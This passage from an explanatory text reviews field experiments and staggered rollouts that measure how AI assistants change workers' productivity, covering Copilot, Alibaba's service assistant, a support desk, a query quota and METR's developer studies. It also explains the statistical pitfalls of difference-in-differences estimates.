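Dillon and colleagues had a much larger effect to measure, and records for almost every working day. Their experiment, discussed in the previous section, tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product from GitHub's coding tool. At the time, a firm could buy no more than 300 licences. Each of the 66 participating firms agreed to assign at least 50 licences at random among at least twice as many workers. The firms chose these workers, mostly analysts, project managers and other professionals in early or mid-career. Microsoft's software then logged each worker's activity for up to 24 weeks.

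Access to an AI assistant cut the time workers spent on email by 1.3 hours a week (95% interval 0.9 to 1.7), and regular users saved 3.6 hours (95% interval 2.7 to 4.4). Regular users replied to about as many conversations as before, at about the same speed. Access also cut email outside working hours by 18 minutes a week, from an average of a little over two hours.

The estimated effect of access to Copilot on time in video meetings is an increase of five minutes a week, with an interval from half a minute saved to ten minutes added. Unlike the imprecise result for documents, this one rules out an average saving of more than half a minute a week. The result is surprising because workers used Copilot more in meetings, where it can transcribe and summarise the discussion, than in email or documents.

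Dillon and colleagues favour the explanation that a worker can change how she deals with her inbox by herself but needs her coworkers' agreement to shorten a meeting. Few of those coworkers had Copilot, and the typical participant had one close coworker with a licence. The researchers also consider whether better summaries might have made meetings more useful, so that people moved more work into them and used up the time they saved. That should have changed the mix of meetings, which hardly changed apart from an early rise in large meetings that looks like training.

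One result fits this account less well. When the main author had access to Copilot, documents with several authors were finished about 42 hours sooner, from a baseline average of 288 hours. These are calendar hours, including nights and weekends. The 95% interval is wide, from 10 to 73 hours. The researchers suggest that Copilot helped authors keep up with their colleagues' edits, which a main author can do without changing anyone else's habits.

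The email result depends heavily on how the researchers measured time. They could not see whether a worker was reading, so they grouped her actions into sessions. A session starts when she opens an email and continues as long as she opens another within 15 minutes. If she opens an email every 12 minutes for three hours, and reads each for a minute before closing it, the software records almost three hours of email. If she opens one every 20 minutes instead, it records about ten minutes. Regular users of Copilot opened about 21 fewer emails a week, from an average of 158, and did their email in fewer sessions. Some of the 3.6-hour reduction may therefore be time between emails that no longer counts as email. Workers would still benefit from fewer interruptions, but they would not have spent 3.6 fewer hours reading email.

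In an earlier report on the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) measured time spent reading email among over 6,000 workers at 56 firms. Copilot users spent half an hour less per week reading email.

The estimated saving also depends on who counts as a user. The 3.6-hour figure comes from the May 2025 version of the paper and covers people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. In a revision from November 2025, Dillon and colleagues report that in the second half of the experiment, the 80% of workers with access who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email. The broader definition spreads the saving over more people, which lowers the average, so both figures may be correct for the same experiment.

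The average worker with a licence used Copilot in 41% of weeks, but firm averages ranged from 6% to 75%. A worker's firm explained 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for the worker's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents, and less than 5% for industry. The researchers suspect differences in training or management, which they could not observe. This variation makes the effect at a new firm hard to predict, even though the experiment measures the average effect of a licence well. A firm where hardly anyone opens the tool will get little from it, and the experiment doesn't show what the firm with 75% use did differently.

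### Three verdicts on one assistant

At Alibaba, Ni and colleagues could measure how fast workers dealt with customers, how satisfied the customers were and whether their problems were solved. The trial ran for four weeks from 23 January 2024, and all the workers had less than a year in the job. Customers with order problems first talked to a chatbot and could move on to a worker if it could not help. At the start of each chat with a customer, workers with access to the assistant saw a suggested diagnosis and solution. The participants handled about 2.56 million chats during the trial.

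The 8.2% cut in the time needed to identify a customer's problem came to about three seconds, since this step took only 36 seconds on average. Whole chats lasted nearly eight minutes, and access shortened them by 5.7 seconds, or 1.1%. Much of a chat can be spent waiting for a seller or another system to approve a solution, which the assistant did not speed up. The platform has 400,000 of these chats a day, so if the effect held for all staff, it would save over 600 hours of chat time a day. The saving in labour would be smaller because workers handle two or three chats at once.

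Customer ratings rose slightly from an average of 3.46 out of 5, and the share of rated chats given only one or two points fell by 1.2 percentage points from 35%. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, but access to the assistant did not change how many they rated, so a shift in who responded probably doesn't explain the improvement.

However, access to the assistant had no detectable effect on how often customers came back about the same problem within three days, which happened in 38% of chats. Ni and colleagues attribute this to Alibaba's rules, which determine what a worker may offer. When the rules didn't allow a refund, the assistant could only help the worker explain that more quickly and clearly.

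The three kinds of measure lead to different decisions, especially once the workers are divided by their earlier ratings:

| Effect of access on | All workers | Lowest-rated fifth | Highest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −8.2% | −6.6% | −4.0% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −5.9% | No significant change |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | +0.04 | +0.81 | −0.28 |
| Share of dissatisfied customers | −1.2 points | −21.5 points | +7.0 points |
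| Repeat contact within three days | No significant change | No significant change | +0.9 points |

Which workers should get the assistant depends on the outcome measured. Workers in every fifth identified problems faster with it, so on that measure alone a manager would give it to everyone. Based on the ratings alone, a manager would give it to the weaker workers but not the best ones. Repeat contacts alone give no reason to buy it, and some reason to worry about its effect on the best workers.

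Each measure can mislead. A chat may be short because the worker was efficient or because she hurried the customer away. A customer may give a low rating to a polite worker who correctly refused a refund. Repeat contacts come closest to measuring whether customers got what they wanted, but they miss people who give up and reveal little about how much effort customers had to make. Customers of workers who used the assistant sent fewer pictures and shorter messages, so they may have been happier because they had less to do, which would be a real improvement even if the outcome was the same.

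As the previous section explained, regression to the mean may exaggerate the changes in ratings at both ends. It is less likely to explain the rise in repeat contacts among the best workers, because the researchers did not use repeat contacts to sort them. Almost all of the extra contacts came within ten minutes of the end of a chat. Ni and colleagues think that the assistant led these workers to spend more time in their other open chats and neglect the customers who were waiting. They estimate that a top worker who went from never using the assistant to always using it would spend 24% more time away from each chat, although this result is only weakly significant.

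The researchers also checked whether the best workers had received harder problems or worse suggestions, and found no sign of either. These workers also did not trust the assistant too much, since they used it in 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the lowest-rated fifth. Divided attention is therefore the best available explanation, but nobody randomised where the workers put their attention. They were also the best of a group of newcomers, and the trial did not include anyone with years of experience.

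### Experiments that randomise customers

An online retailer can avoid many of these difficulties by randomising its customers and counting what they buy. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments at a large cross-border retail platform between September 2023 and June 2024. Each tested generative AI in a different part of the business. The platform randomised customers in most of the experiments and products in one, with samples ranging from tens of thousands to tens of millions.

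With samples of this size, the researchers could detect changes of 2–3% in sales, which would have been too small to detect in the software trials. AI raised sales by about that much when it interpreted customers' searches, and also when it wrote product descriptions. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%. Sales rose in four of the five experiments with detailed data, for a combined gain of about $5 per customer a year. The fifth, in advertising, had no detectable effect.

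The chatbot's effect was large largely because customers in the comparison group had no one to ask before they bought, whereas customers in the search experiment already had a search engine based on machine learning. The 16.3% increase in sales is the effect of getting an answer compared with getting none. Human staff might have raised sales by as much or more, at a higher cost. In the Alibaba trial, customers in both groups could talk to a human, so its estimates describe what the assistant added to a person's work.

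Sales are also an ambiguous measure of whether customers are better off. More people bought something, but buyers did not spend more per order. They might have found a suitable product more easily, or the AI's text might have been more persuasive without being more informative. Fang and colleagues could not separate these explanations, but they found that customers returned no more goods and gave no worse ratings than before. This is some evidence against the second explanation, though not conclusive, because people often keep cheap purchases they regret.

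Interference can also occur when experiments randomise customers or products. A better description may draw a buyer away from a similar product in the comparison group. Even in the experiments that randomised customers, some of the extra sales may have been taken from other shops.

These experiments provide little evidence about jobs. A retailer can learn that AI-written descriptions increase sales by 2–3% without learning whether the people who used to write them now check the AI's text, do something else or have left. The trials at Alibaba and in offices are more useful to an employer deciding how to equip its staff, even though their outcomes are less directly tied to revenue.

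### What the results say about newer tools

The experiments are good evidence that AI assistants help outside laboratories. In offices and at Alibaba, workers with access did parts of their ordinary jobs faster, although nobody told them when to use the tool. The software trials provide similar but less certain evidence. But the gains shrank beyond the step that the assistant supported. At Alibaba, workers spent 8% less time identifying a problem but only 1% less on the whole chat, and they were no better at solving the problem. Office workers spent less time on email but just as much in meetings. In both cases, company rules or colleagues' habits limited the gains, and a better model alone would not have changed these.

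Less experienced people also tended to gain more, both among developers at Microsoft and among the retailer's customers. At Alibaba, the workers with the lowest ratings gained most. The similarity across such different settings is encouraging, but low ratings are not the same as inexperience, and all of the Alibaba workers were new.

The sizes of these effects may not apply to newer AI agents. Microsoft's trial began before ChatGPT was released, with a tool that completed code as a programmer typed. Alibaba's assistant suggested two lines of text at the start of a chat. All of these experiments were over by October 2024, a year before the first results on the Remote Labor Index, where scores have since risen steeply. Handing a whole task to an agent is a different job from accepting or rejecting the next line of code, so there is no reason to expect a gain of 26% from both.

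Current assistants may add less than the old estimates suggest, even though the tools have improved, because the comparison groups have changed as well. In September 2022, a Microsoft developer without Copilot usually had no AI help. By January 2024, 64% of the original comparison group had adopted Copilot. A firm that tests a new assistant today will mostly compare it with the assistants its staff already use, and an excellent tool may add only a little to a good one. Newer tools may also produce more work for colleagues to review, or do well at tasks that no company had thought of giving to the old ones. A firm has to run the experiment again to find out how much a current assistant adds, and it may struggle to find workers who will go without one.

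## Rollouts in which groups get the tool at different times

In a staggered rollout, a firm gives an AI assistant to different groups of workers at different dates, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Workers who would object to going without the tool may agree to wait for it. Many firms stagger access anyway, because they have too few trainers or licences to equip everyone at once, or because they want to find the tool's faults before it reaches every customer.

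Suppose the insurer with 200 clerks has one trainer, who can teach 20 a week. After five weeks, 100 clerks have the tool and 100 are waiting. A researcher can then use difference in differences to compare how much each group's output has changed since the rollout began. Whether the tool caused the difference between the two changes depends on why some clerks went first.

### How firms choose the dates

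If the insurer draws the order by lot, the waiting clerks differ from the others only by chance, and the rollout is a randomised experiment for as long as anyone is waiting. The electronics manufacturer in the GitHub Copilot trials randomised the order in which its teams got the tool. The researcher still has to assume that waiting clerks behave as they would if no tool were coming. If they let their letters pile up until their training day, the tool would seem more effective than it is. One clerk's use of the tool can also bias the result by affecting a colleague's work.

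Logistics, rather than random assignment, often set the dates. An insurer may start with its northern office because the trainer lives nearby. The researcher must then also assume parallel trends, meaning that without the tool, average output in both offices would have changed by the same amount. The northern clerks can be faster throughout, because the method compares changes in output rather than levels. But if a flood in the south brings a wave of complicated claims to the clerks still waiting for the tool, their output drops, and the researcher mistakes the gap for an effect of the tool.

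The parallel trends assumption is hardest to defend when managers choose rollout dates based on how teams are doing. Suppose a team that normally sends 40 letters per clerk a week drops to 30 in a bad month and gets the tool first for that reason. It would have recovered to 40 without the tool, and with it reaches 42. If the other teams stay at 40, difference in differences gives a gain of 12 letters, although the tool added only two. A manager who starts with the teams that seem most ready can cause a similar error, since a team with a keen supervisor may already have been improving.

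Researchers look for such problems in an event study, which estimates the gap between the groups for each month before and after the tool arrives. The struggling team's dip would show up just before its start date. Similar trends before the tool arrives are reassuring, but they can't rule out that a manager acted on something she expected to happen later.

### Why a simple regression can get the effect wrong

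For years, researchers commonly analysed staggered rollouts with two-way fixed effects, a regression that adjusts for each worker's usual output and for monthly changes shared by all workers, then estimates a single effect of having the tool. This works if parallel trends hold and the tool's effect is the same for everyone and constant over time. The estimate can be badly wrong if workers get better at using the tool.

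In this example, two groups of clerks are the same size, and their output would not have changed without the tool. The early group gets the tool in month 2 and the late group gets it in month 3. The table shows how many extra letters each clerk sends per day.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Late group | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between months 1 and 2, the early group gains one letter and the late group gains none, so the comparison correctly gives 1. Between months 2 and 3, the late group's gain rises from 0 to 1, and the early group's rises from 1 to 2 because its clerks are still learning. Comparing the two changes gives 0, although the late group's true gain is 1. The calculation subtracts the early group's learning as if it were a trend that affected everyone.

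The regression averages the two comparisons and gives an effect of 0.5, which is less than either group ever gained. If the early group's gain had grown to 4 in month 3, the regression would have shown a loss of 0.5 letters, even though the tool harmed nobody. In 2021 the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the estimate is always a weighted average of such two-group comparisons, including those in which the comparison group already has the tool.

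Newer estimators leave those comparisons out. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's method, also from 2021, calculates a separate effect for each starting group in each month:

effect for a group in month t = its change in output since the month before it started − the change over the same months among workers who still lack the tool in month t

The researcher then averages these effects. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) still treats them as the quantities to estimate. Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham's method estimates a separate effect for each starting group in each month since it got the tool. It compares each group with workers who never get the tool or, if there are none, with the last workers to get it.

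In the example, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method can estimate only the early group's gain of 1 in month 2, because everyone has the tool in month 3 and there is nobody left to compare with. If a third group never got the tool and stayed at 0, the method would also recover the month 3 gains of 2 for the early group and 1 for the late group. None of these methods helps if the groups would have followed different trends without the tool.

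### A support desk in 2020 and 2021

The best-known study of a staggered AI rollout, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer support agents at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. Most of the agents were in the Philippines and answered American business owners' technical questions by chat. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2025, but the rollout took place mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could ignore it. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers.

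Access to the tool raised the number of problems a worker resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15% of the earlier average of 1.97 (95% interval 12% to 19%). Chats, which had averaged 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. Neither the share of chats that ended in a solution nor customer satisfaction changed significantly. Customers asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often.

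Only a small pilot in this study was randomised, although other researchers sometimes describe the whole study that way. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), for example, cite the study among "controlled experiments". In August 2020 the company randomly assigned the tool to about half of some 50 workers, in a trial that Brynjolfsson and colleagues say lasted seven weeks. They could not identify the workers in the comparison group, so they could not use the random comparison and instead compared the 22 workers who got the tool with everyone who did not yet have it. The 22 resolved 0.20 more problems per hour, a gain of about 10% (interval 2% to 19%), which fits the main result.

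In the main rollout, logistics and managers' choices affected when workers got the tool. Two employees of the tool's developer ran all the three-hour training sessions alongside their other work, and the contract capped the number of users. Within those limits, managers decided who went to which session, usually sending teammates to different ones so that customers would not have to wait. The average share of a team with the tool rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021.

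In the rollout that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, the workers who got the tool were already better at the job. They resolved 2.0 problems an hour before they had it, while workers who never got it averaged 1.7. With the tool they averaged 2.5, so comparing the two groups directly would suggest a gain of about 0.8 problems an hour, or almost half. The estimate falls to 0.37 after adjusting for lasting differences between workers, and to 0.30 after also allowing for time in the job. But these adjustments would not correct the estimate if managers had picked workers who were about to improve.

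The researchers therefore also predicted each worker's start date from when the first person on her team got the tool. This removes the influence of managers choosing which teammates went first, but not of whatever decided which teams went first. The estimate rose to 0.55 problems an hour, which is some evidence that favouritism did not inflate the 15% estimate.

The 15% gain comes from the simple regression. Four newer estimators give gains of 11%, 25%, 26% and 29%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the results similar, but the largest is more than twice the smallest, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Three of the four newer estimates are well above 15%, as one would expect if workers' gains grew with practice, although the event study shows only slight growth after the first month. The estimates may also differ because the estimators weight workers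 and months differently.

Two features of the data add to the uncertainty. Subcontractors did not consistently record which chats ended in a solution, so the 15% figure is based on about 2,200 of the 5,172 workers. The system also sent each chat to whoever was free. As with the shared queue described earlier, this could exaggerate the gain in problems resolved per hour, but it would not explain why the chats became shorter.

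### Novices, top performers and crashes

The tool helped weaker and newer workers most. The least skilled fifth, judged by their speed, solution rates and customer ratings over three months, resolved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth did not resolve significantly more, and their solution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Workers with less than a month in the job gained 0.7 problems an hour, and those with over a year gained almost nothing. After two months, newcomers with the tool did as well as workers without it who had been there for more than six months.

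Regression to the mean could explain part of the difference in gains between skill levels, as at Alibaba. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that output rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds after the tool arrived, whereas regression to the mean alone would have lowered output in the top third. The difference in gains by time in the job is more convincing, because a lucky month does not change how long someone has worked there. The most experienced workers also had small losses in quality. This may be because the tool offered top performers a version of their own methods, and they accepted passable suggestions because doing so took less effort than writing better replies.

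Workers might have learned from the suggestions or merely come to depend on them. The tool's crashes served as an unplanned withdrawal test of this, measuring how people perform once the AI is gone. An engineer's load test caused one such crash on 10 September 2020. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during major crashes, workers who had used the tool for some time still finished chats roughly 15–25% faster than before they ever had it. This improvement appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions most closely but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

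This evidence for learning is suggestive at best. Crashes were rare, and the chats that came in during them may have been unusual. The researchers could measure only how long these chats took, not whether they solved the problem. The estimates also vary widely from week to week. In the sixth and seventh weeks after workers got the tool, chats during crashes were about eight minutes shorter than before, but by the twelfth week the reduction was two minutes and not statistically significant. In the same analysis, chats got about two minutes shorter over the ten weeks before the tool arrived, which suggests some of the improvement was already under way.

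Workers with the tool were also less likely to quit. Among those with under six months in the job, the attrition rate was about 10 percentage points lower, against a baseline of 25%. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for productivity. A worker quits only once, so the researchers had to compare different people instead of the same person before and after getting the tool. If managers gave the tool to workers they expected to stay, workers with the tool would have lower attrition even if it had no effect.

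### A monthly quota of AI queries

Firms can also stagger changes to the rules for using a tool. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that gave about 5,000 employees access to an assistant based on DeepSeek's models in March 2025. Only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to send at least 200 queries a month and threatened to fine repeat offenders 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59% had used the assistant at least once.

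Many employees were filling a quota. Among those who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. The daily number of queries more than doubled towards the end of the month. Gong and colleagues used a language model, which they checked against human judges, to sort the text of every query by relevance to work. They found that 31% of queries were off-task or exact repeats of ones the same person had already sent that month.

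In July 2025, after complaints about the burden, headquarters halved the target. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and local personnel offices interpreted it differently. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched at once, 8 later in the year, and 15 still enforced the old target in December. The switch dates were not randomised, so branches that quickly relaxed an unpopular rule may have been managed better or worse than the others.

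The researchers found no sign that the branches had been following different trends before they switched. Sun and Abraham's method also gave results similar to the simple regression's. Before the change, branches that later switched had averaged 88 queries per employee a month, compared with 67 in branches that never did. That gap isn't small, though with so few branches it could be due to chance.

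Lowering the target cut queries by 29 per employee a month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. The estimated fall in useful queries is less than three, but the 95% interval runs from about 12 fewer to six more, so the lower target may have discouraged some real work with the assistant.

Among just over 500 sales employees in eight branches, monthly sales per person rose by 7%, with an interval from roughly 1% to 14%. The estimate held up when the researchers left out each branch in turn and when they used a test designed for small numbers of groups. But 7% is a large gain for the time saved by sending fewer queries. At five minutes each, 29 fewer queries would save under two and a half hours a month, and even 100 fewer would save only about eight hours, or 5% of a working month. The end-of-month rush may have taken time from sales when it mattered most, but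 Gong and colleagues could not separate the possible causes.

The study shows that query counts can be a misleading measure of take-up. Under the quota, a researcher who defined regular use as 200 queries a month would have counted employees who repeatedly pasted in the same question as regular users, and an effect of use calculated from that count would have meant little. The study also cannot show whether the company was right to impose a quota, because it did so in every branch at once and left no comparison group.

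### What a longer study adds and what it costs

Results from the first weeks can overstate or understate a tool's lasting effect. Some workers try a tool out of curiosity and then drop it. Others need time to trust it. At the support desk, workers with over a year in the job at first followed 30% of the suggestions, compared with 37% among those with under three months, but they caught up within five months. Brynjolfsson said in an interview (Savchuk, 2023, *Generative AI Can Boost Productivity Without Replacing Workers*) that performance often dips when a firm introduces new technology, because retraining people and changing procedures is costly. The support desk had no such dip, but a firm that had one might abandon a useful tool after a month.

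Firms take even longer to reorganise. Dillon and colleagues followed office workers for six months and found changes mainly in what people could alter by themselves. If AI leads a firm to merge two teams or rewrite its refund rules, that may not happen until a year or two after it buys the tool.

But in a staggered rollout, the comparison group shrinks until everybody has the tool. Suppose a firm gives the tool to six equal groups, one at the start of each month. It can estimate the effect in the first month of use from five groups, since each of them starts while at least one other is waiting. It can estimate the effect in the fifth month of use only by comparing the first group with the last. From the sixth month of the rollout, no group is still waiting. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) recommends dropping such periods because they have no comparison group.

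Once every group has the tool, the firm can still compare early starters with late ones. If it chose the order at random, this comparison measures the effect of a few extra months of experience with the tool, not the effect of the tool itself. If both groups have stopped improving, the difference will be zero however much the tool helps.

Long-run estimates are also based on fewer and less typical workers. They come from the groups that started first, which may have been the keenest, and some workers leave before the study ends. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 60% of contact-centre staff quit each year, so a year-long study might end with fewer than half of its original workers. People who disliked the tool may have been among the first to go. The supplier may also have updated the model during the study.

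A firm can avoid some of this by randomly choosing a few teams to wait much longer than the rest. But it loses whatever the tool would have added to those teams' work, and the workers may object, as the developers in Microsoft's comparison group did. The medical-device company had a comparison group until the end of 2025 only because 15 branches kept enforcing a target that headquarters had already decided was too high.

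## Experiments that randomise tasks, and the difficulty of working without AI

A programmer who would refuse to wait six months for an AI tool might still agree to do without it on half of her tasks. METR relied on this in its 2025 study of programmers. Each developer listed real tasks from her own software project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether she could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, she could use any tool she liked, or none. Otherwise, she had to avoid all generative AI, including code completion based on language models. She did the tasks in any order, sent the code for review as usual and reported how many hours each had taken.

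Because the tasks were fixed before randomisation, a developer could not look more productive just by splitting one pull request into two. She could still vary how thoroughly she did each task.

The design also gives a fairly precise estimate from very few people. If METR had put eight of its 16 developers on each side instead of comparing each developer's times with and without AI allowed, one unusually fast programmer could have decided the result. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts, which correlated with actual times at about 0.6, also removes a little over a third of the noise. In METR's data, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but the developers had forecast, before the coin flips, that those tasks would be slightly harder. Adjusting for this lowers the figure to 19%.

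The study included only sixteen developers, so however many tasks they did, it provides much stronger evidence about them than about programmers in general. It also misses effects that extend beyond a single task. A developer may understand her own code less well after an AI tool has written some of it, and then be slower on the next task, which may be one without AI. Her colleagues may spend longer reviewing her work. With AI, she might also take on work that she would otherwise never have put on her list.

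### Sixteen programmers in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and were paid $150 an hour. When they used AI, it was mostly Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

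Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The interval only just excludes zero, so the study is better evidence against a large speed-up than for a slowdown of any particular size. The 19% is the effect of being allowed to use AI rather than of using it. In the screen recordings that the researchers checked, developers did not use AI in 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed, and 54 recordings included three cases of developers using it when it was not allowed. If those rates hold across all tasks, using AI slowed developers by roughly 24%.

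The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but they thought it had taken about 80. Forecasts from outside experts were further off, with the 34 economists expecting a cut of 39% and the 54 machine learning researchers expecting 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at telling which tasks would take long, so their mistake was specifically about AI. If an employer had asked them whether AI was helping, they would have said yes. The recordings show that with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reading the output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working this way took less effort, so developers may have mistaken less effort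 for less time.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about the tools. They knew their code so well that AI could add little, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and much of what a contributor needed to know about them was not written down. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. These explanations are plausible together, but the researchers warn that the study is too small to test them separately.

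Some critics blame the slowdown on inexperience, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Those who had were slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. But that comparison rests on only seven of the 16 developers, and it might take longer than 50 hours to get good at using Cursor. Another objection is that hourly pay rewards slow work. It does so with and without AI, though, so it could explain the result only if AI made people dawdle more.

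The developers may have done more work when they had AI, and this objection is harder to dismiss. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on those tasks. If the extra lines were useful tests and features rather than padding, the extra time was not wasted. However, the developers who said that their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, which is some evidence against this explanation.

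The study covers tools from the first half of 2025, so its results should not be applied to newer ones. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable models could reverse the result. They had early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core code for a task on some of these projects unaided, but tended to leave out tests and documentation.

### The second attempt

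METR began another experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the estimates in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and explained why they did not trust them.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
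|---|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the new estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. People still announced that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, and the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) was written to correct that claim. The original +19% and the later −18% are not directly comparable, because six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second figure and the ten who returned worked on different tasks for a third of the pay.

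The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to join the study because they did not want to do half of their work unaided, even though they could choose the tasks and would be paid $50 an hour. In surveys, 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The lower pay probably made both problems worse, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more (METR, 2026).

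### How withheld tasks change the answer

In a hypothetical example, ten developers have ten tasks each, and every task would take four hours without AI. AI shortens eight of each developer's tasks by only 5%, to 3.8 hours each, and cuts the other two to one hour each. With AI, each developer's ten tasks take 32.4 hours instead of 40, a saving of 19%.

Now suppose four of the ten developers each withhold the two tasks that AI would speed up most. The remaining 92 tasks take an average of 3.43 hours with AI, and the measured saving is 14%. Suppose also that two enthusiasts, for whom AI cuts every task to an hour, refuse to take part. The true saving across all 12 developers is 28%, twice the measured figure.

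The random assignment worked, and 14% is the correct figure for the tasks that developers submitted, but not for programmers' work as a whole. The study will cover less of that work as AI becomes more useful.

This is why METR regards its estimates as probable lower bounds. This reasoning depends on AI speeding up most the tasks that developers expect it to speed up most. Six months earlier, METR had shown that developers could be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. A developer who withholds a task because they expect AI to do it in two hours may be wrong about how long it would take.

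There is a little evidence that developers' expectations were informative this time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis of the public data, found that AI cut time by 6% overall. The cut was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD's rough guess is that the overall speed-up would be about 20% if selection had removed half of the developers and tasks, and those resembled the ones with the highest gains in the data.

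Both steps are questionable. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger, and gave no margins of error. Assuming that half the tasks are missing is probably too much, since METR thinks selection affected a minority of developers and tasks. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld. But the missing tasks may not resemble the best ones in the data. AI could speed them up far more, as in the case of the 20-hour job cut to two.

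Even among the tasks that entered the study, some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If developers drop the tasks that are most painful to do by hand, the remaining ones make unaided work look faster than it is. This undoes the random assignment, though METR judged the problem less serious than the selection of tasks into the study.

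The second problem is measuring how long a task takes. By late 2025 many programmers were setting an agent to work and turning to something else while it ran. Suppose an agent takes an hour to fix a bug, and the developer spends ten minutes giving it instructions and ten checking the result. In the other 40 minutes she fixes a different bug by hand. She could report the first bug as taking either an hour or 20 minutes. Developers told METR that they found such tasks hard to report, and their choice could determine whether AI appeared to help a great deal or not at all with the same work.

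METR thinks it likely that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this on conversations with them and calls its data only very weak evidence about the size of the change. METR's later *Progress Report* (2026), a short summary of its winter's work, makes the stronger claim that the new data suggests "material acceleration". The earlier wording fits the intervals better. It is quite believable that AI tools sped up developers in late 2025, but the second study is weak evidence for any particular amount.

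### What could replace it

METR lists six ways to continue this research and has since tried several. It wants to know how AI affects programming speed partly because faster programming could speed up AI research, the subject of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The smallest change would be a shorter, more intensive experiment with better pay. Some of the people who refuse to give up AI for months would probably do it for a week. Participants could still hold back tasks, unless the researchers also insisted on seeing everything they planned to do that week. A week is also too short to learn much about habits.

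METR could also randomise by developer, so that each uses AI for everything or for nothing. No one would then have a reason to keep particular tasks out of the randomisation. But even more people would refuse to take part, since half would have no AI at all. The study would also lose the comparison between each developer's own work with and without AI, which made 16 developers enough. I expect this design to be the first to fail outside a firm that can require its staff to follow their assignments.

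In a fixed-task experiment, everyone gets the same piece of work, so developers cannot withhold tasks. But the work is no longer their own, so they lack the familiarity with the code that was one of the most likely reasons for the slowdown in early 2025.

The other options do not use random assignment. In *Analyzing coding agent transcripts* (2026), Deng of METR used 5,305 records of METR staff working with Claude Code, a programming agent, to look for an upper limit on the time it saved them. Such records show what people did with AI, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. Questionnaires leave that estimate to the workers. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers, their median estimates of the change in the value of their work were 1.4 to 2 times. METR itself doubts the size of the effect, and there is good reason to, since the developers in 2025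 were wrong about their own speed.

Both methods also have trouble with work that people do only because AI makes it quick. A programmer might have an agent build a chart of her project's test results, which would have taken her 20 hours by hand. Without AI she would have skipped the chart, so she has not saved 20 hours. METR therefore distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the change in the value of the work, which can differ widely.

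Finally, METR can test agents without human participants. This avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but an agent's test score may not reflect its effect on real work. METR has found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes the tests in one popular benchmark. Agents are also nearing the maximum scores on existing tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

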